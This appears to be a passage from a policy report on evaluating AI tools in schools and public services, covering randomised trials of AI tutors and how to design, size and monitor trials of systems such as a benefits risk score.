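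The paper's abstract gives the 5.5-point advantage over human tutors without its 95% interval, which ran from −1.4 to 12.4. LearnLM was probably at least as good as the human tutors here, and may have been better. But the trial compared a tutor using AI with a tutor working alone, so it doesn't show what would happen if a school removed the tutor. When tutors changed LearnLM's drafts, it was most often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had had enough. An unsupervised version might have been just as accurate but lost more of its pupils. Since each pupil could get both kinds of chat, the trial also couldn't measure the effect of months with only one kind.

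The trial in Sierra Leone was larger and left the teacher in charge of the class. It enrolled 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8, and the analysis covered 1,423. For eight weeks, teachers built half of their maths lessons around Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which leads pupils through a problem step by step. Pupils worked in pairs towards goals the teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class. Their maths scores rose by 0.258 SD relative to those of pupils who had standard lessons, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

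That is a remarkable gain for eight weeks, but there are reasons to want a second trial. Nearly a fifth of the enrolled pupils are missing from the analysis, and Google helped run the study of its own product. The lessons also changed in several ways at once, and working in pairs with clear goals might have helped without any AI. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more, so a ministry that wants to help the weakest pupils would have to check that the tutor doesn't leave them further behind.

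### The wider record on generative AI

A November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford gives the best overall picture. They looked for studies that could show cause and effect, mostly randomised trials, and found 52, up from 20 in their review eight months earlier. Of these, 42 examined tools for students and 12 tools for educators, with some covering both. Most of the new studies of students took place in universities, and few lasted long enough to show whether gains persist.

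They mainly conclude that AI seems to help students more when they use it to understand something than to produce work, but that neither use helps reliably. Some of the largest school trials had disappointing results. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a maths practice platform for 6,997 American pupils. The tutor slowed pupils down, so they answered fewer questions, and they had learned no more overall when tested later. The comparison was demanding, because pupils without the tutor had the same platform and could get through more practice. *One Click Away* (2026), a two-year trial of the AI tutor Khanmigo in Tennessee, found a small gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year.

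Students often like tools that don't help them. In an English trial by Kreijkes and colleagues (2026), 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied texts by taking notes, by using a chatbot or by doing both. They preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, yet those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered least. Walker and colleagues describe several university studies in which students found an AI tool easier or more enjoyable but learned no more from it. This is probably partly because learning feels like hard work, and students can learn less when a tool does that work for them.

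Tools for teachers have an equally mixed record. Tutor CoPilot suggests what a human tutor might say next during a live maths session. In a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, it made pupils more likely to master the topic, and helped the pupils of weaker tutors most. In Turkey, 193 teachers took part in a trial of a general chatbot for planning lessons and writing materials. Average exam scores didn't change, but pupils became less motivated, and scores fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting below-average results. Those teachers mostly used what the chatbot wrote with little revision. Good, timely advice may help weaker teachers, while a tool that takes over their preparation may make them less effective. The two trials differ in so many ways that this is only a plausible guess.

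Most of these trials used models now well out of date, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes and can probably explain things better. They are also much better at doing homework, which could worsen the problem seen in the Turkish maths trial.

### What carries over to other public services

Careful selection, earlier studies and awards didn't guarantee a measurable improvement from classroom software, and there's no obvious reason why they should be more reliable for a benefits score or a hospital system. Staff approval is also poor evidence, as Colorado's trial of an assistant for benefit claims showed too. Any improvement measured in a short, closely supported test will probably be smaller when ordinary offices use the system for a year.

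The Turkish maths result needs more thought before anyone applies it elsewhere. Pupils go to school to learn to do things themselves, so an exam without the tool is the right test. An official decides claims so that people get the right amount of money, and if the software is always available, it may not matter that the official would do worse without it. It matters a great deal if the software breaks down, or if the office relies on the official to catch the software's mistakes. An agency that relies on human oversight should therefore test some staff without the software after they have used it for several months.

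Good trials will be harder to run in other services than in schools. Almost every pupil produces a test score within a year, at little extra cost, and every score helps to measure the software's effect. Most patients and claimants have no bad outcome, so trials that count bad outcomes need many more people. The Maine trial could detect a benefit with 2,850 pupils, whereas confirming a modest benefit from the Kenyan decision aid AI Consult would take about 139,000 people.

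| Service | Outcome to measure | When anyone knows it | Can the service undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | Marks on a standard test | Within a school year | Usually, with extra teaching |
| Clinic | Recovery, which many patients would reach anyway | Days to years later | Not a death or a cancer found too late |
| Benefit office | Whether the decision was right, if someone rechecks it | After a review or an appeal | It can repay the money but not reverse an eviction |
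| Court | Whether a released defendant returned for trial; unknown for those kept in jail | Months later | It can release someone but not give back the time |

Most harm in schools can be reversed, but not all of it. A pupil who loses a term of maths at 12 can catch up, but one who fails a university entrance exam because of a bad tutor may not get a second chance. Still, it was acceptable for schools to let thousands of pupils try 16 unproven products and find out afterwards that they had gained little. A year of wrongful refusals at a benefit office would not be acceptable in the same way. A trial there needs closer checks on harm while it is running, and a rule for stopping early. The federal software study had little reason to emphasise either.

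A null result also means something different for a benefits score than for classroom software. If maths tutoring software has no average effect and no pupil does much worse, the school has wasted some money and lesson time. A benefits score with no average effect could be speeding up payments for most people while wrongly cutting off a few hundred. Average test scores fairly summarised the classroom software's effects, but a trial of a benefits score would have to count wrongful refusals separately.

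## Designing a trial for a system that keeps changing

To run a randomised trial of the benefits score, the agency first has to decide what to randomise. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests randomising who gets access to a system, when they get it, or who gets encouragement to use it. Access can be randomised by claim, official or office, so with timing and encouragement the agency has five options. Each allows a different kind of contamination, where the comparison group picks up some of the system's effects.

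### What to randomise

| What the lottery assigns | In the benefit office | How contamination can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Half of all claims get a score | One official handles both kinds and learns what a high-scoring claim looks like |
| Staff | Half of the officials see scores | Officials discuss claims or pass the hard ones to a colleague who has the score |
| Sites | Half of the offices get the score | Staff move between offices |
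| Timing | Lots decide which offices start first | Waiting offices change their methods early or hold back difficult claims |
| Encouragement | Everyone has the score, but half get training and reminders | Trained officials teach the others |

Contamination usually makes a system's effect look smaller than it is. Randomising whole offices prevents most of it but takes a much bigger trial.

AI also makes it harder to keep a trial's comparison group from getting the treatment. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers experienced in studies of how AI access changes people's performance. One pointed out that patients in a drug trial's comparison group probably can't get the drug elsewhere, whereas people in an AI trial's comparison group can easily cheat. If 30% of them use another chatbot that helps just as much, the measured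 difference shrinks by 30% and the trial needs about twice as many people. The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, and an amnesty afterwards for people who admit breaking the rules. In a public service, it is usually better to record such use than to ban it, because the agency wants to know what its own chatbot adds to the ones citizens already have.

Randomising encouragement, such as training, suits a system that everyone can already use, but it needs a large sample. Suppose training raises the share of officials who use the score from 20% to 50%, and using it cuts decision times by ten days. Training changes the behaviour of only 30% of officials, so average decision times in the trained and untrained groups differ by three days. Detecting that difference takes about 11 times as many claims as a trial in which everyone in one group uses the score and nobody in the other does. The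 method also assumes that training affects decision times only by getting officials to use the score.

Officials will know whether they have the score, and those who do may work harder because they expect it to help. The people who check their decisions don't have to know who had it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) also recommends giving the comparison group the same screen with the AI features turned off, so that a better layout isn't counted as an effect of AI. That is the right comparison if the agency could buy the new screen without the score. If the two are only available together, the agency should test them as a package.

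### Better, or no worse

A superiority trial tests whether a system improves an outcome. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the system is at most a fixed margin worse than the existing service. Both are needed to test the claim that the benefits score will lead to fewer long waits and no rise in wrongful refusals.

The whole confidence interval has to stay within the margin, as with the limit suggested earlier for wrongful refusals. If officials wrongly refuse 2% of claims with or without the score, the trial needs about 12,300 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of half a percentage point. This assumes the lottery assigns claims one by one.

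A harmful system can pass a trial if most officials ignore its score, because wrongful refusals will then be about the same in both groups. Kelly and colleagues make the intention-to-treat effect the main result and add an estimate for people who used the system as assigned. Both results should pass before the system is called "no worse".

Small increases in error can also add up over repeated updates. If each version's rate of wrongful refusals can be up to half a percentage point higher than the last, four updates could raise it from 2% to 4% without any version failing. The agency should therefore keep comparing new versions with the original service, or set a maximum rate for all versions.

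### Naming the groups in advance

If a system has no effect, an analyst who tests it on 20 subgroups of claimants still has about a 64% chance of finding at least one effect that is significant at the 5% level, assuming the tests are independent. ASSISTments, a homework tool, seemed to help weaker pupils more in one large trial and stronger pupils more in another. The trial plan should specify the few subgroups that matter and what the agency will do if the system harms one of them.

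Testing whether a system affects a small group differently takes many more people than measuring its overall effect. Kelly and colleagues note that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample of the main comparison. That figure applies when the two groups are equal in size and the difference is as big as the main effect. If one group is a tenth of all claimants, as with those who need an interpreter, the test takes about 11 times the sample.

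The claim about the score is slightly different because it concerns whether wrongful refusals rise within the interpreter group. Ruling out a half-point rise in that group takes 12,300 interpreter claims per trial arm, or about 123,000 claims of all kinds. Few agencies have that many. An agency with fewer could recruit offices with many interpreter users, or accept a one-point margin for that group, which takes about 3,100 interpreter claims per arm.

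Medical researchers have two checklists for recording such choices, SPIRIT-AI for the trial plan and CONSORT-AI for the published report. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the usual reporting standard, including the algorithm's version and how people worked with it. Kelly and colleagues argue that both checklists assume a medical setting and a product that stays the same. Their own 33 guidelines apply to any field and include registering the plan, choosing one main outcome and recording harms the same way in both groups. Nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better trials, and a small agency would struggle to follow them all.

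### Consent when people can't leave

Someone who needs benefits can't refuse to have their claim decided, whereas a patient can usually refuse to join a drug trial and still get the standard treatment.

For an advice chatbot, ordinary consent works. The agency can explain the trial on the first screen, ask people to agree, and send anyone who declines to the phone line. For the benefits score, asking each claimant for consent causes two problems. Some would agree only because they feared that refusing would count against them. Those who agreed might also differ from those who didn't, so the result might not hold for everyone the agency scores later.

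It may be fairer to randomise offices, announce the trial publicly and let any claimant ask for a decision made without the score. The official guidance advises taking such plans to an ethics committee at the design stage, and the committee can judge whether public notice can adequately replace individual consent. Claimants in both groups must still get everything the law entitles them to.

An agency that launches an untested score everywhere exposes more claimants to it than a trial would, and learns less. This answers the objection that a trial means the state is experimenting on the poor, but only if the agency really doesn't know whether the score is better. The agency must also run the trial properly. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, argue that researchers must take the design and analysis of field experiments seriously because these experiments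 directly affect the people in them. A trial too small to show whether the score is better puts claimants at risk without giving the agency the evidence it needs.

An independent panel should see the harm figures during the trial and have the power to stop it. If the panel checks five times and uses the usual 5% significance level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. That may be acceptable for wrongful refusals, where a false alarm would only pause the trial. The panel should use a much stricter threshold for declaring early success.

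### How many people a trial needs

Suppose an education ministry wants to know whether the maths tutor raises scores by at least 0.10 SD, which is typical of what large trials of good classroom software have found. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. If a lottery assigned pupils one by one, the number needed in each arm would be:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 1,570

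The 1.96 comes from using a 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power. The effect size is squared, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pupils.

But the ministry will probably randomise whole classes, and pupils in one class resemble each other because they share a teacher and a neighbourhood. The intra-class correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.15 and classes have 25 pupils, the ministry has to multiply its sample by:

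1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6

That gives about 7,200 pupils, or 289 classes, in each arm, and twice as many in the whole trial.

Testing more pupils in the same classes helps little, because classmates tend to get similar results. Testing only ten pupils per class would require 369 classes per arm but roughly halve the number of pupils tested. Adjusting for earlier test scores helps more. If last year's marks explain half of the variation both between and within classes, the trial needs only about 145 classes per arm.

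Most studies of how AI affects people's performance are small. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. A trial that splits 110 people into two equal groups has 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.53 standard deviations, which is larger than nearly any effect a year of classroom software has produced. If a trial that small finds no significant effect, a substantial one could still exist.

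Kelly and colleagues suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations in fields that have no benchmarks, but education has benchmarks, and they are lower. Kelly and colleagues also want new claims about AI to meet a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, because early false positives could set bad precedents. The stricter threshold would require about 70% more participants. They allow a looser one for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, a size that most serious trials in public services would reach.

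Rare harms need a separate calculation. Under the "rule of three", if no harm occurs in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit on the harm rate is about 3 divided by *n*. This is the basis for the earlier warning about a pilot with 300 people and no serious harm. If a chatbot answers 3,000 people and none is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, because at that rate all 3,000 would escape harm about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 cases without serious harm.

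The rule assumes that somebody would notice every harm. If nobody follows up the people the chatbot told to stay at home, some of them may have been harmed even if the trial recorded no events in 3,000 cases.

### Are trials too slow for AI?

A common objection to a trial of this size is that the product tested will no longer exist by the time the results are published. Alicea and McCormick (2026), in *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, write that randomised trials assume a stable product that people use consistently, and that most early AI tools meet neither condition. They would build evidence in stages, starting with quick rounds of testing and revision in real classrooms. Researchers would first find out whether a tool changes what teachers do, then run a large trial once the tool was stable and early results looked good.

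*AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, quantifies the objection. By mid-2026, AI studies were on track to make up one in five trials newly added to two large registries of economics and development research, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. CGD found that 741 AI-related projects were planned to last an average of 11.3 months, during which the main AI companies would typically release more than three generations of models. Publication takes longer still. In CGD's worst case, these studies would be out of date before anyone saw the results, and no government would use them.

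Redbox, a language-model tool for civil servants at the UK's Department for Business and Trade, seems to be a good example of a system that changed before its evaluation was published. Its trial ended in March 2025, and the central government team that wrote the original software retired it that December. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the department had developed its own version much further and renamed it. In July the government replaced the department. The evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (Department for Business and Trade, 2026), came out on 28 September, 18 months after the trial ended.

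But randomisation doesn't explain the delay. *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan based on surveys before and after people got access and a week-long user diary. It mentions no randomised comparison group. The same department published its evaluation of a Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot (2025) about eight months after the pilot ended. Reporting was also slow before AI. The Behavioural Insights Team says one of the UK government's first randomised trials, of a scheme called Growth Vouchers, took ten years to give an answer. In these cases, a fixed publication date would have saved more time than a weaker study design.

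Some findings also remain true after the model changes. In the chest X-ray trial, the bottleneck came after the report, and a better model won't add scanner slots.

It still makes sense to build evidence in stages, because a ministry shouldn't spend a year testing an AI tutor that crashes or that teachers ignore. Alicea and McCormick describe a study comparing two versions of an AI coaching tool for teachers, a standard one and one that emphasises student-centred instruction. Such comparisons can be quick and cheap. British guidance has also moved towards this approach. According to the Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026), the Treasury's evaluation manual now has an annex on "Test and Learn", which means adapting a programme repeatedly before assessing its full impact.

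The weakness of Alicea and McCormick's plan is that it leaves the large trial for later. If the trial has to wait until the product is stable, and the vendor updates the product every few months, the trial may never happen even as the product spreads. Alicea and McCormick themselves say that early-stage research is no substitute for trials. An agency that adopts their plan should set a date or a number of users beyond which the product can't expand without a comparison group.

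### Keeping up with new versions

Evaluators can freeze the product during the trial, which gives a clear answer about a version that may soon be replaced. Freezing it can also be hard to arrange. One of Paskov's interviewees found that a supposedly unchanged model had started refusing far more requests. Evaluators should record the version every day and run a fixed set of questions each week to catch unannounced changes.

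There are several ways to let the product change without losing the comparison, and each gives something up.

One option is to randomise the order of the rollout. Suppose 40 offices get the system in four batches of ten, three months apart. Evaluators can compare ten offices with 30 in the first quarter, 20 with 20 in the second and 30 with ten in the third. After nine months, no offices are left to compare with, so the trial can't measure slower effects. Later batches also start with a newer model, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the update from the effect of starting late.

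An agency can keep a comparison group by randomising indefinitely. If it handles 100,000 claims a year and withholds the score from a random tenth of them, it can reliably detect a rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to about 2.4%. But if the model changes every three months, each version gets only a quarter of the claims, and the smallest rise the agency can reliably detect doubles to about 0.8 percentage points. Some claimants also have to go without a system that may be helping everyone else, though the agency can spread that burden by regularly redrawing the group.

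Data from a trial of an old version can also help evaluate a new one. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) uses the fact that two versions of a model often give the same output for the same case. Suppose the tested score flagged 10% of claims. A more accurate new version still flags most of these, drops some, and flags another 1% of claims that the old one did not flag. For claims that both versions flag, evaluators can use the trial results as long as a more reliable score doesn't make officials' decisions worse. For claims the new version no longer flags, they can look at similar claims in the trial group that had no score. But nobody in the trial saw a flag on the extra 1%, so the cautious assumption is that officials would wrongly refuse all of those claims. That could add up to one percentage point to the rate of wrongful refusals, which is a lot when the starting rate is 2%.

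Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including several different models in the original trial, so that more of a later version's outputs match ones already tested. They also warn against adopting an update just because it is more accurate. In their simulated example, one model predicts disease correctly 62.5% of the time and another 47.5%, yet about 48% of patients survive with the first and 71% with the second. The more accurate model raises alerts mainly for obvious cases, where an alert adds little. The method works for scores and alerts, but it would be hard to apply to a chatbot, which rarely gives the same answer twice.

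To get results sooner, the agency could have reviewers recheck a random sample of refusals within two weeks instead of waiting a year for appeals. It should still follow the first claimants for the full year to see whether offices that do well on the early measure also do well on the later one. Even if they do, the same may not be true of the next version of the system. If an update also drafts officials' case notes, for example, reviewers may see tidier files and find fewer errors when the decisions are no better.

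The remaining option is to test the policy of updating rather than a single version. *Trials of Intervention Principles* proposed this in 2015 for health apps, arguing that freezing an app during a trial locks in its defects and often proves the value of something outdated. Under its proposal, the trial tests the principles behind the app, and developers can improve the app as long as they keep to those principles. For the benefits score, the principle might be: "Officials see a ranking based only on these facts, with reasons, and decide every claim themselves." The agency would also write down which changes are allowed and which tests each update has to pass.

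This approach can't show which version caused the effect. Paskov and colleagues explain that if every user gets an update at the same time, the comparison can remain valid, but it measures the effect of using a changing system over that period. If only some users get the update, the comparison may no longer be valid. *IDEAS (Integrate, Design, Assess, and Share)*, a framework for developing digital health products, warns that overly dramatic changes also weaken a trial. Replacing a ranking with a chatbot that recommends a decision, for example, would be a new product.

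If a public body will accept the vendor's updates anyway, its best choice is usually to test the policy of using the system as it is updated, because that is what it is buying. It should keep a randomised comparison group for as long as it can, since a good average over a year could include three months with a bad version.

### When a lottery is impossible

In its guidance on AI tools, the College of Policing calls a randomised trial the most robust way to evaluate impact. Sometimes an agency can't run one because a minister has already announced a national launch or the system has been running for years, but it still has three reasonable designs to choose from.

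A cut-off can partly replace random assignment, as it did in the Wisconsin study of risk labels. The agency might use the score only for claims above £500 a month, then compare claims just above and just below that amount. This design needs many more claims than a randomised trial because most are too far from the cut-off to help much, and it provides little evidence about the largest claims. It fails if officials alter claims slightly to move them across the cut-off, or if something else changes at the same amount, such as a rule that a senior official checks every claim over £500.

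A staggered design applies difference-in-differences to offices that start using a system at different times for practical reasons. The usual risk is that the early offices were already improving faster. A less obvious problem arises when the system's effect grows. Suppose an early office decides claims two days faster than before in its first year with the score and six days faster in its second. A late office starts in that second year and becomes two days faster. Over that year the early office improved by four days and the late one by two, so using the early office as the comparison would wrongly suggest that the score made the late office two days slower. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing new users only with offices that haven't started yet.

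Matching is often the easiest design and the least reliable. Evaluators pair each person who used the system with a similar person who didn't, but they can match only on what the records contain. That helps explain why the early figures for the AI stethoscope, which came from a matched comparison, looked so much better than the randomised result.

Staff who volunteer to use a new tool may also differ from their colleagues in ways that aren't recorded. The Department for Business and Trade reports that about 70% of the 1,000 licences in its Copilot pilot went to volunteers and the rest to people chosen at random. If the department had drawn the random names from a fixed list and also followed the people on it who weren't picked, it would have had a small randomised trial for the price of another survey.

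## Checking whether the system is used as intended

When a trial finds no effect, the result is hard to interpret if staff hardly used the product, as in the AI stethoscope trial. Evaluators can make sense of such results by measuring implementation fidelity, which is how closely staff deliver a programme as intended.

In *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (2007), Carroll, Patterson and colleagues warn that evaluators who don't check whether a programme was delivered as intended can't tell a bad programme from a badly delivered one. Skipping this check used to be normal. In *Program integrity in primary and early secondary prevention* (1998), Dane and Schneider reviewed 162 studies of prevention programmes from 1980 to 1994. Only 39 set out how they documented fidelity, and only 13 of those took fidelity into account when analysing the programme's effects.

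### What to measure

| Aspect | Meaning | How researchers have measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Staff deliver the content the designers specified | Trained coders scored videos of parenting classes |
| Dosage | How much of the programme people receive | Staff logged hours of treatment, and researchers compared them with the plan |
| Quality | How well staff deliver it | Observers marked trainers down for too much talking and too little practice |
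| Responsiveness | Whether the people involved engage with it | Participants kept logs and calendars |
| Adaptation | What staff change | Researchers interviewed staff and watched them work |

Carroll and colleagues treat dosage as part of adherence, and quality and responsiveness as reasons why adherence is high or low. This distinction helps to organise an investigation. If officials open the benefits score for only half of the claims, the agency can see the shortfall in the log, but it then has to find out whether the officials distrust the score, lack training or find it slow.

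Officials may also ignore a system's advice because it is vague. In a study that Carroll and colleagues cite, family doctors were almost twice as likely to follow clear, detailed guidelines as vague ones. The label "high risk" is vague because it doesn't give the official anything specific to check, such as a declared rent that doesn't match the tenancy agreement.

Asking staff what they did is easy but unreliable. *Implementation Matters* (Durlak and DuPre, 2008) cites a substance abuse prevention study in which observers' records of how much of the program was delivered predicted all three outcomes, while providers' own reports predicted none. Software logs don't depend on memory, but they can show that a page was open without showing that anyone read it.

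### How much delivery affects results

Durlak and DuPre reviewed research on more than 500 programmes for children and teenagers, many of them aimed at problems such as drug use and bullying. They found 59 studies that directly tested whether better delivery was linked to better results, and in 45 of these it was, for at least half of the outcomes. In a separate analysis they describe, mentoring programmes that monitored delivery had an average effect of 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for those that reported no monitoring.

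Most of this evidence is correlational. A school that delivers a programme well probably has a good head and settled classes, and its pupils might have done better anyway. Cause and effect can also run the other way, from pupils' response to delivery. Carroll's team describe a school health programme in which teachers left out parts when pupils seemed uninterested.

Across 46 drug prevention programmes, the average effect was 0.02 SD. Using a statistical model, researchers estimated that it would have been 0.24 SD, twelve times as large, if every site had delivered its programme consistently and intensively and the comparison pupils had received no other drug education. This is a projection, and comparison pupils in real schools do get other drug education, so 0.02 is probably the better guide for a school deciding whether to replace its existing lessons.

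Delivery doesn't have to be perfect. Durlak and DuPre found that programmes often had good results at around 60% of full delivery, that few studies got above 80%, and that none recorded 100% for every provider. Differences of 20 to 40 percentage points between providers in the same study were common. An average of 70% across ten offices could therefore mean that all ten deliver 70%, or that five deliver 95% and five deliver 45%.

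### Strict fidelity or local adaptation

Some researchers want staff to follow a programme exactly, because the evidence applies to the version tested in the trial. Staff who adapt a programme may drop the hardest part, which could be the part that works. Others reply that no design fits every workplace, and that staff will abandon one they can't adjust. The three studies in Durlak and DuPre's review that measured adaptation all found that it was associated with better results. But three studies are not many, and adding a step is very different from leaving one out.

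Carroll and colleagues describe a compromise in which the essential components stay fixed and staff can vary the rest. It is hard to know which components are essential. Ideally, researchers compare results across studies in which different parts were missing. Where nobody has done this, Carroll and colleagues recommend delivering the whole programme as designed.

Few AI products have that kind of evidence, so the agency will have to use its judgement and write down its rules before the trial. For the benefits score, it might require an official to read the whole file and record a reason before refusing a claim. Offices could still choose when to work through the ranked list, or add a phone call to the claimant. If an office began automatically stopping payments when the score was high, the trial's results wouldn't apply, because the office would be running a different programme.

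### Khanmigo in Tennessee

The trial of the AI tutor Khanmigo shows how much usage records can add to a result. Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low ran the trial, described in *One Click Away*, for two years in 18 middle schools. Pupils who were behind in maths already had small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes scheduled daily. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend this time on Khan Academy, a practice website, with Khanmigo available beside each exercise. Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions but did not give answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the schools included practice software without conversational AI.

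Scores in the Khanmigo grades rose relative to the other grades by about 0.06 SD a year on average over the two years, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year alone. The 95% interval barely excludes zero for the second year and barely includes it for the two-year average. A term-by-term analysis, which the researchers had registered as their main one, found a significant gain. They had also registered the state's annual exam as a main outcome, but those results aren't out yet.

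Practice alone, without the AI, could account for this whole gain. Pupils in the Khanmigo grades practised for about 30 minutes a week, and their scores rose by roughly 0.007 SD for each hour. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the tutor found gains of 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used their time best. The trial can't separate the AI's effect from that of practice because it had no third group using Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

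Message logs from 563 pupils in the second year show a similar pattern. Although 96% of these pupils messaged the tutor at least once, the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

| What pupils sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to the tutor's questions | 39.4% |
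| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A maths question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk" | 12.6% |
| Jokes, chat and other off-task messages | 9.3% |

The bare answers are hard to interpret. Pupils may have been making little effort, but a tutor that keeps asking questions will get short answers anyway.

A vendor could truthfully advertise that 96% of pupils used its tutor, but a school that saw only this figure would not know that pupils wrote nothing to the tutor after most of their mistakes. In January 2026 Khan Academy made its tutor, Khanmigo, more visible by having it open by itself soon after the page loaded, but the researchers detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it.

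The package may still be a good purchase at about $15 per pupil per year. But a school that bought it for the conversations would be paying for something its pupils mostly ignored. The school should find out whether practice software without AI would work as well for less money.

### Helpers for a literacy tutor

If pupils don't use an AI tutor, an obvious remedy is to have a person sit with them. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two US school districts. All pupils in each trial had scheduled time with an AI reading tutor. Some, chosen by lottery, also had a helper who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were after-school programme staff in one district and older pupils in the other.

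| | After-school trial | In-school trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 174 | 181 |
| Ever used the tutor, without a helper | 61% | 53% |
| Minutes per week, without a helper | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes per week with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Extra stories read per week with a helper | 0.20 (up 71%) | 0.92 (up 80%) |
| Effect on reading scores | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

The effects on reading scores could easily be due to chance, as could the one extra minute in the after-school trial. The helpers did get pupils to read more, even though check-ins and reflection took up about half of each session, but the 80% rise amounted to less than one extra story a week. The tutor's provider says pupils typically start to benefit at around 30 minutes a week, and neither group came close to that.

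These trials show that reserving time for a tutor isn't enough to get pupils to use it. In Tennessee, pupils practised for about half an hour a week in compulsory sessions. In the literacy trials, pupils were supposed to have two half-hour sessions a week, and nearly half of those without a helper never logged in. Because hardly anyone used the reading tutor as much as recommended, these trials don't show that it is useless.

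### The 5 percent problem

Vendors often report results only for pupils who used a product as recommended. A study by Khan Academy's own researchers, covering 99 districts, reported an effect of 0.26 standard deviations for pupils who practised for at least 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7% of pupils did. *The 5 Percent Problem* (Laurence Holt, Education Next, 2024) reports similarly low shares for several rival products.

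If the software caused the whole 0.26 SD and everyone else gained nothing, the average gain across all pupils would be 0.26 × 0.047, or about 0.01 SD. Very few trials are large enough to detect an effect that small. The software probably didn't cause all of the 0.26 SD, because pupils who practise every week without much prompting tend to be keener on maths already.

Low use can result from teachers, schools or a program's design, not just from pupils' choices. A Harvard study of DreamBox, another maths program, found that differences in use depended more on teachers and schools than on what pupils preferred. One program offered explanatory videos but deducted points for watching them because it counted them as hints, so few pupils watched.

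Holt suggests that schools could pay only for the time pupils spend on a product. This would protect school budgets, but it would reward vendors for keeping children at a screen. He also suggests paying only for growth in achievement, but without a comparison group, schools would be paying vendors for the work of the schools' own teachers.

### From everyone assigned to those who used it

A buyer may still want to know what a product does for the people who use it. A trial can provide an estimate, given one important assumption. Suppose a maths tutor has an intention-to-treat effect of 0.06 SD, and 30% of the pupils assigned to it used it. If the other 70% gained nothing, the average gain came entirely from the 30%, so their effect is:

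0.06 ÷ 0.30 = 0.20 SD

The calculation assumes that being assigned to the tutor made no difference to pupils who didn't use it, and that nobody in the comparison group had the tutor. The first assumption would be false if, for example, teachers used the tutor's reports to plan lessons for the whole class. If non-users gained even 0.02 SD that way, the effect on users would be about 0.15 SD.

Dividing by 0.30 increases the estimated effect and its uncertainty by the same proportion. A 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.11 SD becomes one from about 0.03 to 0.37 SD, so the larger estimate is not stronger evidence. It is also not an estimate of the effect if everyone used the tutor, because the pupils who avoided it might benefit less.

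It is tempting to skip this calculation and compare users with non-users directly. In the following example, the test has an average of 50 and an SD of 10:

| Average score | Without the tutor | With the tutor offered |
|---|---|---|
| The 30% who use it if offered | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| The 70% who don't | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| All pupils | 50.0 | 50.6 |

The tutor adds 2 points (0.20 SD) for those who use it, but when the school compares users with non-users, it finds a gap of 7 points (0.70 SD). The other 5 points reflect differences that existed before anyone used the tutor. Adjusting for last year's marks would remove some of the gap, but marks don't fully capture motivation or help at home. In the literacy trials, Robinson and colleagues found that pupils who used the tutor were higher achieving and less likely to receive special education than those who didn't.

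The comparison can also make a good product look bad. If officials open the benefits score mainly for difficult claims, the claims where they used it will contain more mistakes than the rest, even if the score prevented some.

In Tennessee, the researchers faced a related problem because pupils left the remedial sessions once their maths was good enough. By the last term, 40% of the pupils in the study had left the sessions. Dropping them from the analysis would have left only the pupils the tutor had helped least, so the researchers kept everyone in the main analysis. Only about 60% of the assigned pupils were in the sessions in the second year, so the same kind of calculation as above turned an overall effect of 0.08 SD into about 0.14 SD for participants. This figure is too high if pupils who had left were still benefiting from their earlier practice.

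Dividing an effect by a measure of use attributes the whole effect to that use. Dividing the Tennessee result by the number of conversations gives 0.04 standard deviations for each weekly chat, which *One Click Away* treats as implausible. Pupils who chatted more had also practised more, and practice is the more likely cause.

### Judges and risk scores

Officials, like pupils, can ignore a system, and they have more authority to do so. In 2011 Kentucky required the use of a risk score in deciding whether an arrested person must post money bail to be released before trial. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied the effects. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, but more than half of that rise had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson said that judges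 "were going back to their prior ways."

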